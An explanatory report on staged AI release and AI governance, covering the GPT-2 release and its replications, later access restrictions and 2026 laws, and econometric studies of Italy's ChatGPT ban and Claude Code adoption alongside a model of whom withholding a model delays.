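# Predicting How Developers and Users Respond to Staged AI Release and AI Governance

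## Staged release, governance measures and the forecasts behind them

Staged release means making an artificial intelligence (AI) model available in steps, with time between them to watch what happens and adjust. Each step can release a larger version of the model, give more people access, or let users do more with it. OpenAI, an AI company, brought the term into use in 2019 with GPT-2, a language model. A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict the next word, and can therefore write text.

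Staged release is one of many governance measures, which include the rules, commitments, thresholds, disclosure duties and access restrictions that companies and governments adopt to change how people build or use AI. Every measure depends on a guess about how people will respond. A company that holds a model back for six months expects somebody to make use of the delay. A legislature that requires developers to report accidents expects them to keep looking for accidents and report the ones they find. If the guess is wrong, the measure can achieve nothing or do harm, even if everyone complies with it.

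### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (also called weights), the numbers that training adjusts and that make up the finished model. AI researchers at the time normally put such models online for anyone to download, but OpenAI released only a small version and withheld the larger ones, the training data and the training code. In its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss it again in six months.

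The words "staged release" came later. OpenAI added them to the post in May, when it published the next model up, and MIT Technology Review described the change as a revision of the company's stance. In February, then, other developers could not tell how long the withholding would last. The final timetable comes from OpenAI's closing report, by Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*:

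| 2019 | Parameters | Published alongside the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Research paper |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes; a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | First version of the report |
| November | 1.5 billion | Updated report |

(Older accounts give the first three sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which were OpenAI's original counts.)

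OpenAI feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news, impersonate others, fill social media with abusive or fake posts, and automate spam and phishing. It acknowledged that some researchers could rebuild the model and publish it, but believed that its strategy "limits the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this" and would give the field time to talk.

Many researchers disagreed. Some thought it was a publicity stunt, and others thought withholding was pointless because replication would come so quickly. The best independent account of what followed is Shevlane (2023), *The artefacts of intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis that draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. It quotes a New York University professor who was confident that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results "within a month or two".

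He was roughly right about the effort required. A team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, started work in April on Grover, a similar model that specialised in fake news articles, and finished in late May. Like OpenAI, the team held back its largest version. But Shevlane points out that the team put the training code online and emailed the full model to researchers after doing little more than searching for their names online.

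In June, Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, announced in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* (2019) that he had rebuilt the full model in about 200 hours of work and would publish it on 1 July unless someone gave him a convincing reason not to. OpenAI's head of policy called him and explained the dangers of disinformation, but did not quite persuade him. A researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that works on the safety of very advanced AI, then told him that GPT-2 itself mattered little compared with a habit of caution for later, more dangerous systems, and Leahy immediately decided not to publish. His copy turned out to be much weaker than the original, so he probably withheld very little.

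On 22 August two students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of 1.5 billion parameters that was somewhat weaker than OpenAI's largest and better than its second largest. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 and argued that if two master's students with no experience in language modelling could do this, so could an overwhelming number of others. They had also built a replacement for OpenAI's unpublished training data. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that this dataset was being downloaded close to 500,000 times a month. In September the software company Salesforce released a model of 1.6 billion parameters that was easier to steer than GPT-2.

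OpenAI's February post had not mentioned the companies that rent out computing power. One of them, Google, had no interest in misuse or publication norms, but it removed the replicators' main obstacle by giving Leahy and the Brown students free computing time. Leahy suspected that someone at Google found it funny. Shevlane preferred Gokaslan's explanation, which was that code for training a large model has to suit a particular make of chip, so every published replica trained on Google's chips advertised them over those of its rival NVIDIA.

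Several companies followed OpenAI's lead, though seldom because they shared its fears. Hugging Face, then a small maker of conversational AI, said it would release nothing bigger until OpenAI did. One employee told Shevlane that going first would have been unfair, since the company had borrowed so much from GPT-2. The Israeli company AI21 thought the risk of fake news was overemphasised but followed anyway, out of respect for colleagues. NVIDIA published the code for a model of 8.3 billion parameters but not the model, to avoid bad press, according to an OpenAI employee. A forecast that treats "the AI community" as one actor will miss that companies, unlike students, have internal reviews, lawyers and press officers who can stop a release. Shevlane calls the outcome a partial success, with about four to seven months passing before a malicious actor could have downloaded something comparable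 to the full model.

### What OpenAI learned about misuse

During those months OpenAI watched online forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. Solaiman and colleagues sorted possible misusers into three tiers: people with little skill and few resources, people with moderate programming skills who might build a spam tool, and well-resourced groups such as state-backed hackers. Among the people they could observe, they found talk of misuse but no sign of anyone writing the code for it. Those who discussed misuse showed little understanding of the technology. The researchers attributed the talk to press coverage of the launch, and it had declined by mid-May.

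Outside partners tested the unreleased models under contract. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, and OpenAI reported scores out of ten of 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million and 6.91 for the largest. The small gain between the last two made OpenAI more willing to release the largest model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that extra training could make GPT-2 write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, but OpenAI could not find anyone misusing the model in practice.

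This evidence is weaker than it looks, because there may have been little misuse even if OpenAI had not held the model back. The Brown replica helps a little, since it let anyone download a model almost as strong for nearly eleven weeks before OpenAI's last release, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. That is some evidence against the idea that many amateurs were waiting to misuse the model once they could download it. It is almost no evidence about state-backed groups, which do not plan in public forums. Solaiman and colleagues themselves concluded that staged release mainly affects actors at the low and middle of the range of resources and motive, and has little effect on the groups at the top.

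### The parts of a behavioural forecast

A forecast of how people will respond to a measure has five parts. It names the measure, the actor, the action that the measure should change, the counterfactual (what would have happened without the measure) and a time horizon. OpenAI's February predictions break down like this:

| Part | Forecast about misusers | Forecast about other developers |
|---|---|---|
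| Measure | OpenAI withholds the larger models | OpenAI withholds the larger models |
| Actor | Spammers, fraudsters, propagandists | Groups able to train a similar model |
| Action | Producing fake text in bulk | Publishing an equivalent model |
| Counterfactual | OpenAI publishes everything in February | OpenAI publishes everything in February |
| Time horizon | None given | None given |

"Limits the initial set of organizations" gives no time horizon, so it fits almost any outcome and nobody can score it. If OpenAI had instead predicted that no outside group would publish a model of comparable strength within six months, the forecast would have been correct, though only by eight days, and the same forecast over nine months would have been wrong.

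A behavioural response is the difference between what an actor does under a measure and what it would have done without it, and nobody observes that counterfactual. Some substitutes (models, suppliers or routes that offer roughly the capability a measure withholds) exist because of the measure, so it is wrong to treat all the replicas as models that would have appeared anyway and that OpenAI's policy failed to stop. Had OpenAI published the full model in February, Leahy and the Brown students would have had little reason to build another. Leahy told Shevlane that declaring something off limits makes it more enticing to people like him, and Gokaslan and Cohen set out to supply exactly what OpenAI had withheld. Salesforce and NVIDIA, however, had their own reasons to build large models and might well have done so regardless.

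### From published weights to hosted access

OpenAI released GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, in June 2020 through an application programming interface (API) instead of repeating the GPT-2 method. Customers sent text to OpenAI's computers and received text back, but never had a copy of the model. A member of OpenAI's policy team described this to Shevlane as following up on "unfinished business from GPT-2". The API was also OpenAI's first commercial product, and the commercial motive is hard to separate from the wish to address issues left over from GPT-2.

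*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) explains why the change matters. A developer cannot take back weights it has published, and anyone who has them can pass them on or remove their safeguards. A developer that hosts the model can choose its users, monitor what they do, and close an account or remove a function that proves dangerous. OpenAI could not reverse any stage of the GPT-2 release, so it had to get its forecast right beforehand. Hosted access lets a developer notice and correct a poor forecast after release. This protection lasts only while the weights stay private. Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service in 2022, planning to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days.

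"Staged release" used to mean publishing bigger and bigger models. Now it usually means opening a hosted model to a few users before many, or launching it with some functions disabled, such as the option for customers to train it further on their own data. Anthropic's Project Glasswing took the first approach, giving selected software defenders early access to a model. A developer that picks the early users itself may be tempted to choose friendly testers. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a 2021 survey, proposes that a neutral board choose them instead, partly so that testers need not fear losing access after unflattering findings.

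Few other laboratories copied GPT-2's approach of releasing successively larger versions in stages, but many became more restrictive about access. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) surveyed releases from 2018 to 2022 and found that closed and limited access to language models became more common after GPT-2, especially for powerful models from large companies. GPT-2's example and the commercial value of keeping a good model private may both have contributed, but the survey can't be used to separate their effects.

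### Measures in force in late 2026

Governments have since added their own measures. Some restrict or suspend access, some require disclosure, and some let officials or auditors examine a model. Many apply only above a threshold of revenue or computing power. Five of these measures matter most here.

- **The US executive order of June 2026** called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare (October 2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, describes the result as licensing in practice.
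- **The White House Accord on Super Intelligence**, of 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters (December 2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reported that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.
- **California's SB 53**, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days.
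- **New York's RAISE Act** takes effect on 1 January 2027. The Paypers (November 2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, gives its main terms: developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
- **The European Union's AI Act** bans some uses of AI and places duties on others according to risk. The National Law Review (July 2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, reported that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

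### How people can respond

Lawmakers usually count on people to comply, as drivers do when they slow down after a town lowers the speed limit. People can also avoid a rule by making sure it does not apply to them, as a seller does by pricing a house just below the point where a higher tax begins. They can switch to a substitute, as smokers do when a cigarette tax leads them to vape. A firm that faces new limits on night work for its staff can pass the work to a contractor. A restaurant kitchen can comply only on paper, by filling in the whole week's fridge temperatures on Friday afternoon.

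Developers can also comply with a voluntary norm in name only. In 2019 Microsoft researchers released the chatbot DialoGPT without the short piece of code it needed to produce text, because its replies could be offensive. Replacement code was easy to find, and Shevlane notes that one of the researchers linked to it from the project's page.

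## How the effect of a measure on behaviour is measured

Comparing behaviour before and after a measure can mislead if something else changes at the same time. Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, on 31 March 2023. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) examined the ban's effect on Italian programmers using data from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Italians who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles were less active on the working days around Easter (9 April) than in late March. But activity fell by a statistically indistinguishable amount among their counterparts in Austria and France, which had no such ban, so the likeliest explanation is that people were on holiday.

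A before-and-after comparison combines the effect of the measure with the effects of everything else that changed at the same time, such as a holiday, a new model or an existing trend. It can also hide a real effect if those other changes pushed behaviour in the opposite direction. A forecaster needs the counterfactual, which is how people would have behaved without the measure. The methods below all estimate it from people the measure did not reach.

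### Difference-in-differences

Suppose Country A suspends an AI coding tool and neighbouring Country B does not. These invented figures give the number of code changes that programmers in each country upload per week, in thousands:

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A (tool suspended) | 100 | 104 | +4 |
| Country B (no suspension) | 80 | 92 | +12 |

Weekly uploads rose by 4,000 in Country A, which had the suspension, and by 12,000 over the same period in Country B, which did not. If Country A would also have gained 12,000 without the suspension, it would have reached 112,000, so the suspension reduced its uploads by 8,000 a week. Data from Country A alone would not show this reduction. The estimate is the change in the group with the measure minus the change in the group without it: 4,000 − 12,000 = −8,000.

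The "if" in that calculation is the parallel-trends assumption. Write Y(0) for the outcome that would occur without the measure. The assumption is that its average change is the same in both groups:

E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | measure] = E[Y(0) after − Y(0) before | no measure]

The groups can start at different levels, because only their changes without the measure have to match. The estimated effect depends on whether those changes are compared as absolute numbers or percentages. Uploads in Country B grew by 15%. If uploads in Country A would have grown at the same rate without the measure, rather than by the same number, they would have reached 115,000, and the loss is 11,000.

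*Using causal diagrams to assess parallel trends in difference-in-differences studies* (2025) sets out two conditions for the method besides parallel trends. People must not change their behaviour in anticipation of the measure, and the comparison group must be unaffected by it.

The best-known application is a study of the minimum wage by the economists David Card and Alan Krueger. New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in April 1992. Card and Krueger compared the change in fast-food employment there between February and November with the change in Pennsylvania. They assumed that, without the increase, employment in New Jersey would have changed as it did in Pennsylvania. *Life Sequence Transformer* (2025), which describes the study, says that researchers rarely validate this parallel-trends assumption.

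Researchers cannot directly test the assumption that the groups would have moved together without the measure, because they cannot observe that scenario. They can check whether the groups moved together before the measure, or run a placebo test, in which they pretend that the measure began on some earlier date and see whether the method still shows an effect. Passing these tests makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it, because two groups can move together for years and then diverge for a reason unrelated to the measure.

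### Synthetic control

When no single neighbour resembles the place that adopted the measure, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares that place with a weighted average of several neighbours. The weights cannot be negative and must add up to one, and the researcher chooses them so that the average follows the adopting place as closely as possible before the measure. After the measure, the average with the same weights estimates what would have happened without it.

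The Country A example can be extended with Country C, where uploads rose from 130,000 to 135,000. A mixture of 60% Country B and 40% Country C has 100,000 uploads before the suspension, the same as Country A, and 109,200 afterwards. Country A actually had 104,000 afterwards, so the estimated loss is 5,200 uploads, compared with 8,000 when Country B was the only comparison.

In a real application, the synthetic control needs to match the treated place over many periods, since almost any place can be matched at one moment by luck. *Estimating Causal Effects with Observational Data* (2025) recommends a reasonably large pool of possible comparison units and a reasonably large number of periods before the measure. Researchers may also be tempted to choose the pool that gives the answer they prefer. *Dynamical systems theory for causal inference with application to synthetic control methods* (2018)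 warns that they can cherry-pick their controls because the weights depend only on statistical fit.

Kreitmeir and Raschky used a version of synthetic control to see whether Italians got around the ChatGPT ban. Their data covered 25 European Union countries from mid-March to 7 April. On the first working day after the ban, Italian Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a scale of 0 to 100. The increase faded over the next three days and averaged 21 points for the week. The scale measures interest relative to other searches, not the share of Italians who looked for a VPN.

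People who search for a VPN may not go on to use one, so Kreitmeir and Raschky also measured use of Tor, a free network that hides its users' locations. The number of Italians entering Tor through its publicly listed computers hardly changed, but the number using "bridges", unlisted entry points that are harder to block, rose by about 10%. The search and Tor data are both consistent with people trying to regain access to ChatGPT, though neither source records what anyone did once connected.

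### Three estimates of one ban

The ban lasted four weeks. The authority objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a mass scale to train its models. OpenAI blocked Italian users, made changes that satisfied the authority, and restored access on 28 April. The ban gave economists a rare opportunity to measure its effect on behaviour, because it came without warning, applied to the whole country at once and did not apply to neighbouring countries.

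Three papers used Italy's ban on ChatGPT to estimate how losing access affects programmers' output. All three applied difference-in-differences to public GitHub activity, but each reached a different conclusion. Kreitmeir and Raschky's first paper appeared within three weeks of the ban. They replaced it a year later with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which used a larger sample. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) followed programmers for sixteen weeks.

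| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub users | Over 8,000 | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Control countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | 2 working days before the ban, 2 after | 4 working days before, 4 after | 8 weeks before, 4 during, 4 after the ban was lifted |
| Main outcome | Whether a user published a release that day | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
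| Main estimate | Down about 50% | No significant overall change | Down 6.4% |
| Newer users | No significant change | Output up | Output down 15.2% |

The 50% figure covers only releases, which are finished versions of a program packaged for other people to install. About 2.4% of the programmers with a listed organisation published one on a given day, and the ban cut that by an estimated 1.2 percentage points on 3 and 4 April. The sample had roughly 960 such Italians, so the estimate amounts to about a dozen fewer of them publishing a release on each of the two days. The margin of error runs from a fall of about 10% to one of about 90%. Total activity did not change significantly, and programmers without a listed organisation showed no effect on any measure. Releases were back to normal over the next three working days. Kreitmeir and Raschky attributed the fall to time people lost looking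 for ways around the ban.

In the 2024 paper, Kreitmeir and Raschky no longer treated releases as a separate main outcome. They measured whether each user had done any productive work on a given day, using one definition of their own and two from earlier studies. They found no significant effect on output, either overall or among experienced users. The only clear decline across the whole sample was in how often users closed issues (logged bugs and requests), which fell by about 0.45 percentage points from an average of 1.4%.

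Less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, became about two percentage points more likely to do productive work on a given day, up from roughly 24%, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The rise in output was statistically significant at the usual 5% level on one of the three definitions and only at the looser 10% level on the other two. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving novices faulty code that took them a long time to fix, though they concede that it may simply have distracted them.

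Bonabi and colleagues counted new projects, commits (saved changes to code) and pull requests (proposals to merge a change into a project) as contributions. Commits make up about nine tenths of the total. The researchers matched Italian users with French and Portuguese users who had similar profiles, past activity and programming languages. Italy's ChatGPT ban lowered output by 6.4%, with a margin of error from about 2% to 10%, and output returned to normal once ChatGPT was available again. Output fell by 15.2% among the newest quarter of users. The middle half had an estimated fall of 5%, which was not statistically significant, and the estimate for the most experienced quarter was close to zero.

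### Where the differences come from

Bonabi and colleagues' results do not support their own explanation for the disagreement, which is that software development goes in cycles and four days is too short to see the effect of losing a tool. They estimated the effect week by week and found the largest fall, 7.9%, in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied. They found no significant loss in the second and third weeks. A longer window does help in another way, because eight weeks of earlier data give a much better idea of normal output than four days do.

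The choice of countries probably matters less. France is in all three comparisons, and Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) got similar results when they dropped each control country in turn. Results from short windows near a holiday are still fragile. The last day of their window was Maundy Thursday, a public holiday in most of Spain but not in Italy.

The choice of outcome explains why the 50% effect disappeared, and it also gives a reason to distrust that figure. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers as they adopted successive kinds of AI coding tool. The full set of tools raised commits by 180% but releases by only 30%, because people still had to review the code and decide when to publish it. If AI affects releases least, it would be strange for a ban to halve them while leaving the volume of everyday coding unchanged.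 Demirer and colleagues did not study chatbots separately, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The two papers may also disagree about novices partly because they measure different outcomes. A programmer who goes from ten commits a day to five has halved her output by Bonabi and colleagues' count, but a yes-or-no measure of daily work shows no change. However, Kreitmeir and Raschky report that their results look much the same when they use counts, so the choice of outcome cannot fully explain the conflict. The papers also define novices differently. The "less experienced" half in the 2024 paper includes people with six years on GitHub, while Bonabi and colleagues' novices are the newest quarter. Nobody has yet shown why the two papers find effects with opposite signs.

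The remaining possibility is that Italians switched to another chatbot. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that they could still use Anthropic's Claude and Google's Bard. Bonabi and colleagues contradict this, reporting that Bard reached the European Union in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe in May 2024. They conclude that no rival general-purpose chatbot was available, but their list omits Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on an OpenAI model and was in preview at the time.

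Programmers could also turn to GitHub Copilot, a paid tool that suggests code as they type. To test for this, Bonabi and colleagues split the projects by whether Copilot fully supported their languages. Output fell by 5.2% in the supported projects and 8.5% in the others. The researchers considered these declines similar and concluded that few people had switched. Switching would make output fall less in the supported projects, as it did, but the difference is too small relative to the margins of error to show whether many people switched.

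Their check on VPNs is weaker. They re-estimated the effect using only the first week of the ban, because they reasoned that few people would have had a VPN by then, and got similar results. But Kreitmeir and Raschky's data show that interest in VPNs peaked on the first working day of the ban.

Switching pulls these estimates towards zero, and so does including people who never used ChatGPT. None of the papers could identify the users. If a third of Italian programmers had been using it and the rest were unaffected, an average fall of 6.4% would mean a fall of about 19% among the users. The larger number is the one needed to judge how useful ChatGPT is to a programmer, but a government forecasting the effect of a ban needs the smaller one, since people will get around the next ban too.

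For that purpose, Bonabi and colleagues' 6.4% is the best of the three estimates, because it has a longer baseline, matched users and an outcome that is not rare. It is still shaky. The calculation uses about 299,000 weekly observations, roughly a fifth of what 88,022 users would supply over sixteen weeks. The test for parallel trends could also easily have missed a problem. In one week well before the ban, the gap between Italy and the control countries differed by 6.6% from its level just before the ban. That is slightly more than the estimated effect of the ban, yet the test found no significant difference.

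### Claude Code and staggered adoption

Italy lost access to ChatGPT all at once, but more often people gain access to a tool, or come under a rule, at different times. A staggered design uses the people not yet affected as controls for those who already are.

People who have already adopted a tool can be misleading controls for people who adopt it later, because their own behaviour may still be changing. Suppose a coding agent adds two uploads a week in a person's first month with it and four from the second month on. Ana starts in March and Ben in April. Between March and April, Ana's output rises by two uploads a week, and so does Ben's. A researcher who uses Ana as Ben's control will wrongly conclude that the agent had no effect on him. Older statistical methods made such comparisons automatically, but newer ones exclude them. Using later adopters as controls requires a stronger assumption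 than using people who never adopt. According to *Efficient Difference-in-Differences and Event Study Estimators* (2025), the groups must then follow parallel trends before adoption as well as after it.

In *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, Quispe and Xu (2026) used this design to study whether Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, led people to work in programming languages they had not used before. Claude Code can read a project, edit its files, run the program and fix errors, while the developer gives instructions and checks the results. Anthropic previewed it in February 2025 and opened it to everyone in May.

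Claude Code normally adds a line to each commit naming Claude as co-author. Quispe and Xu collected 7.8 million commits with this line and used the date of each developer's first one as the adoption date. Their final sample had 2,813 developers who adopted Claude Code between April and September 2025 and 2,533 who adopted it between October 2025 and January 2026. The later group served as controls only until they adopted it. To measure the outcome, Quispe and Xu identified the language of each of the 57 million files the developers changed over 28 months.

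Before adoption, early adopters worked in an average of 0.9 languages a month (below one because it includes months with no public activity). The estimated effect was 2.5 extra languages in the month of adoption, 1.2 a month later and 0.7 the month after that. Developers also started using 1.2 languages that they had not used earlier in the data, about four times the usual monthly number, but that effect was almost gone a month later.

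Part of this effect is automatic, because a developer's first Claude commit sets the adoption date and most such commits contain code in a language that then counts towards the result. When Quispe and Xu removed the languages in that first commit from the developer's entire record, the effect in the adoption month fell from 2.5 to 1.6. They got about the same figure when they left out every commit that Claude had signed. When they moved everyone's adoption date back by a year, the effect was practically zero, as it should be. They also dropped 214 developers who had used a rival agent before Claude Code, which they could detect only from signed commits.

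The serious problem is that developers chose when to start using Claude Code. Someone who decides to build an app in Rust, a language she doesn't know, may install Claude Code for that reason. Rust and Claude then appear in her record in the same month, though she would have used Rust anyway. Some of the results fit this explanation. The number of languages was already rising in the month before the first signed commit, which Quispe and Xu attribute partly to people trying the tool before leaving a visible trace. The average number of commits, about 11 a month before adoption, rose by 35 in the adoption month, as one might expect if people were starting new projects. None of the checks can rule out this explanation, and Quispe and Xu call their estimates associations, not settled causal effects.

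Researchers can measure the effect of adopting an AI tool more reliably when the reason for adoption is unrelated to the developer's plans. Regional launches of a free version, price changes and eligibility cut-offs may provide such a reason. A company that releases a model in stages could do better by choosing at random who gets it first, so that the early and late groups would differ only by chance. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, used the same method in an experiment on programmers' productivity, randomly deciding whether AI was allowed on each task. Companies have a reason to select early users instead, since they want people who are trustworthy or will give useful feedback, but the behaviour of those users is the least reliable guide to how everyone else will behave.

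### What defeats these methods in AI governance

Italy had millions of internet users and more than twenty similar countries to compare them with, but rules for AI developers often apply to only a handful of companies. Researchers commonly judge a synthetic control with a placebo test, in which they repeat the analysis as if each untreated unit in turn had been treated, then rank the real effect among the false ones. If one country of 25 adopts a measure and its effect ranks first, the probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 25, or 4%. With one company out of six, the probability can't be lower than 1 in 6, or 17%, however large the effect. *Inference for Synthetic Controls via Refined Placebo Tests* (2024) notes that many of the method's best-known applications have only a few control units. The White House accord of September 2026 is even harder to evaluate, because all six companies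 named in it agreed to the same commitments. The developers left to compare them with are smaller or foreign, and there is little reason to expect their trends to be parallel. For rules that apply only above a numerical threshold, researchers can instead look for bunching just below it.

Users who move into the control group can exaggerate an estimated effect as well as dilute it. Suppose a government suspends one company's model and 100,000 of its users move to a rival. If a researcher uses the rival as the control, the estimated effect is a loss of 200,000 users, because the first company lost 100,000 and the control gained 100,000, even though just as many people are using AI as before. The standard methods assume that what happens to one unit does not affect the others, as *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018) states. Any study of a suspension such as that of Anthropic's Fable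 5 in 2026 has to deal with this problem. A measure can also reach the control group without any law requiring it. If a company changes its product worldwide to satisfy a European rule, American users get the change too, so they no longer show what would have happened without the rule.

Demirer and colleagues faced a similar difficulty, since developers who show no public sign of using AI may be using it privately. They therefore took controls from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had the tools. This approach instead assumes that nothing else made the two years differ. To test that assumption, they looked at developers who had adopted non-AI tools and found very small effects.

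New models also arrive at the same time as new rules. Difference-in-differences can handle a launch that affects both groups equally, but launches seldom do, because each company has its own schedule. GitHub, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all released coding agents between February and June 2025, according to Quispe and Xu's history of coding tools. If a rule had taken effect for one of those companies in that period, its effect would have been almost impossible to separate from the effects of that company's launch and its rivals' launches.

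The Italian ban was useful to researchers because it was unexpected, whereas most laws give years of notice. A developer that expects to fall under New York's RAISE Act in January 2027 may well have written its safety framework in 2026. A study that measures change from January would treat that framework as part of the baseline and underestimate the law's effect. Anticipation can also exaggerate an effect. If developers hurry to release models before a rule begins, the drop in releases afterwards will look larger than the one the rule itself caused. Quispe and Xu could allow for one month of early reaction, but a law that is debated for two years has no obvious date from which to measure its effect.

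Even a well-designed study needs data, and AI companies own most of it. Demirer and colleagues relied on confidential records from Microsoft, GitHub's owner, to see who was using Copilot, and had no equivalent records for other companies' tools. Quispe worked on his study while a research associate at Microsoft–GitHub, and Xu works for GitHub. Both teams could track the use of Claude Code only because it leaves traces in public projects. Researchers can't track safety spending or a company's internal use of its own models this way.

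Disclosure laws will produce some of this information, but only from the day they start. Reporting under California's SB 53 began in January 2026, and there is no comparable count of incidents for 2025, so nobody can say whether the law made them rarer. To measure how a reporting duty affects the events it covers, someone has to start counting them before the duty takes effect.

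## Whether holding a model back delays the people it is meant to delay

The usual case for holding a model back is that it buys time. Suppose a company builds a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. If it keeps the model from the public for a year, software makers can fix many of those flaws before criminals get a tool that finds them. The argument has three premises:

1. People who would misuse the model cannot soon get something equally good elsewhere.
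2. The delay lasts long enough for somebody to do something useful with it.
3. People who would do good with the model lose less from the wait than people who would do harm.

OpenAI's critics attacked the first premise in 2019 by predicting that others would quickly rebuild GPT-2. The third premise is easier to overlook. Holding a model back can delay a hospital's small IT department more than a foreign intelligence service, because the intelligence service may be able to steal the model or use a rival's while the hospital goes without.

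### Commey's model of who waits

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models the third premise mathematically, dividing the people affected into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for a substitute. Opportunists would misuse a model if it were easy to get, but won't go to much trouble. Defenders are the many organisations and volunteers who maintain and protect software.

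While the developer restricts the model, each adversary and each defender waits a random time for an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that these waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so someone who has searched for a year is no more likely to succeed next month than someone who started yesterday. The probability of still having no substitute after t years is

P(no substitute after t years) = e^(−λt)

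where λ is the group's rate of finding substitutes and 1/λ is its average wait in years. Rates for independent routes add up. A group that would succeed by theft at a rate of 0.3 a year and through a foreign developer at 0.4 has an overall rate of 0.7.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, which give average waits of about 12.6 and 17.1 months. The formula then gives the share of each group that still lacks a substitute:

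| Time under restriction | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% |

If the developer had published the model at the start, everyone would have it. After one year, publication makes a difference only to people who would otherwise still be waiting, 39% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders. If the model is equally useful to both groups, publication helps the defenders more. Opportunists hardly look for substitutes, so their rate is close to zero and publication gives them almost the full capability.

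Commey also adds up how long each group has the capability over all future years, counting later years for less. With a discount rate of ρ, the expected total is

A = λ / (ρ(λ + ρ))

At Commey's discount rate of 0.35 a year, restriction leaves adversaries with 2.09 discounted years of access and defenders with 1.90, while immediate publication would give both groups 2.86. A group's discounted access (A) always rises with the rate at which it finds substitutes (λ), so restriction gives adversaries an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Commey calls his results elementary, but they are useful because they turn a vague claim about buying time into two rates that somebody could try to measure.

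### Why faster adversaries do not settle the question

Even at Commey's baseline rates, restriction makes the average sophisticated adversary wait more than a year. Defenders wait longer, which counts against restriction but doesn't cancel the benefit of delaying adversaries.

Harm from opportunists can easily outweigh the net gain from publication. Suppose a unit of capability prevents as much harm in a defender's hands as it causes in a sophisticated adversary's. At one year, publication adds 0.50 units for defenders and 0.39 for sophisticated adversaries, a net gain of 0.11. But it also adds one unit for opportunists. If they do even 12% as much harm per unit as sophisticated adversaries, publication does more harm than good.

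Adversaries may also get more out of the model than defenders do. Commey's baseline assumes this, with a usefulness of 1.10 for adversaries and 0.95 for defenders. With those values, publication adds more to the adversaries when measured at any date in the first seven months, and more to the defenders after that. The rates could also be the other way round. If they are 0.2 for adversaries and 1.5 for defenders, publication adds 3.7 times as much to the adversaries as to the defenders after a year.

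To rank whole policies, Commey assigned values to misuse, protection, other benefits and irreversible losses. Giving selected defenders a head start before publication came out best at his baseline. Immediate publication with safeguards, meaning built-in refusals that a skilled user can remove, was a close second, and permanent restriction was well behind both. He then tried 2,048 combinations of assumptions:

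| Policy | Share of combinations in which it ranked first |
|---|---|
| Immediate publication with safeguards | 43.6% |
| Head start for selected defenders, then publication | 31.3% |
| Permanent restriction | 18.3% |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | 6.8% |

These shares depend on the ranges Commey chose, so they are not probabilities. Permanent restriction won 7.7% of the time when he narrowed the ranges and 32.3% when he widened them. How its share changed with each input is more informative. The share fell from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of adversary rates to 12.9% in the fastest, and rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of opportunistic misuse to 38.2% in the highest. Over the ranges he considered, how much harm opportunists would do mattered more than how fast sophisticated adversaries could find a substitute.

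### How far open-weight models trail

Commey calls his rates illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The best available evidence concerns open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Researchers usually measure how far these models trail closed ones by counting the time between an open model's release and that of the earliest closed model that scored about as well.

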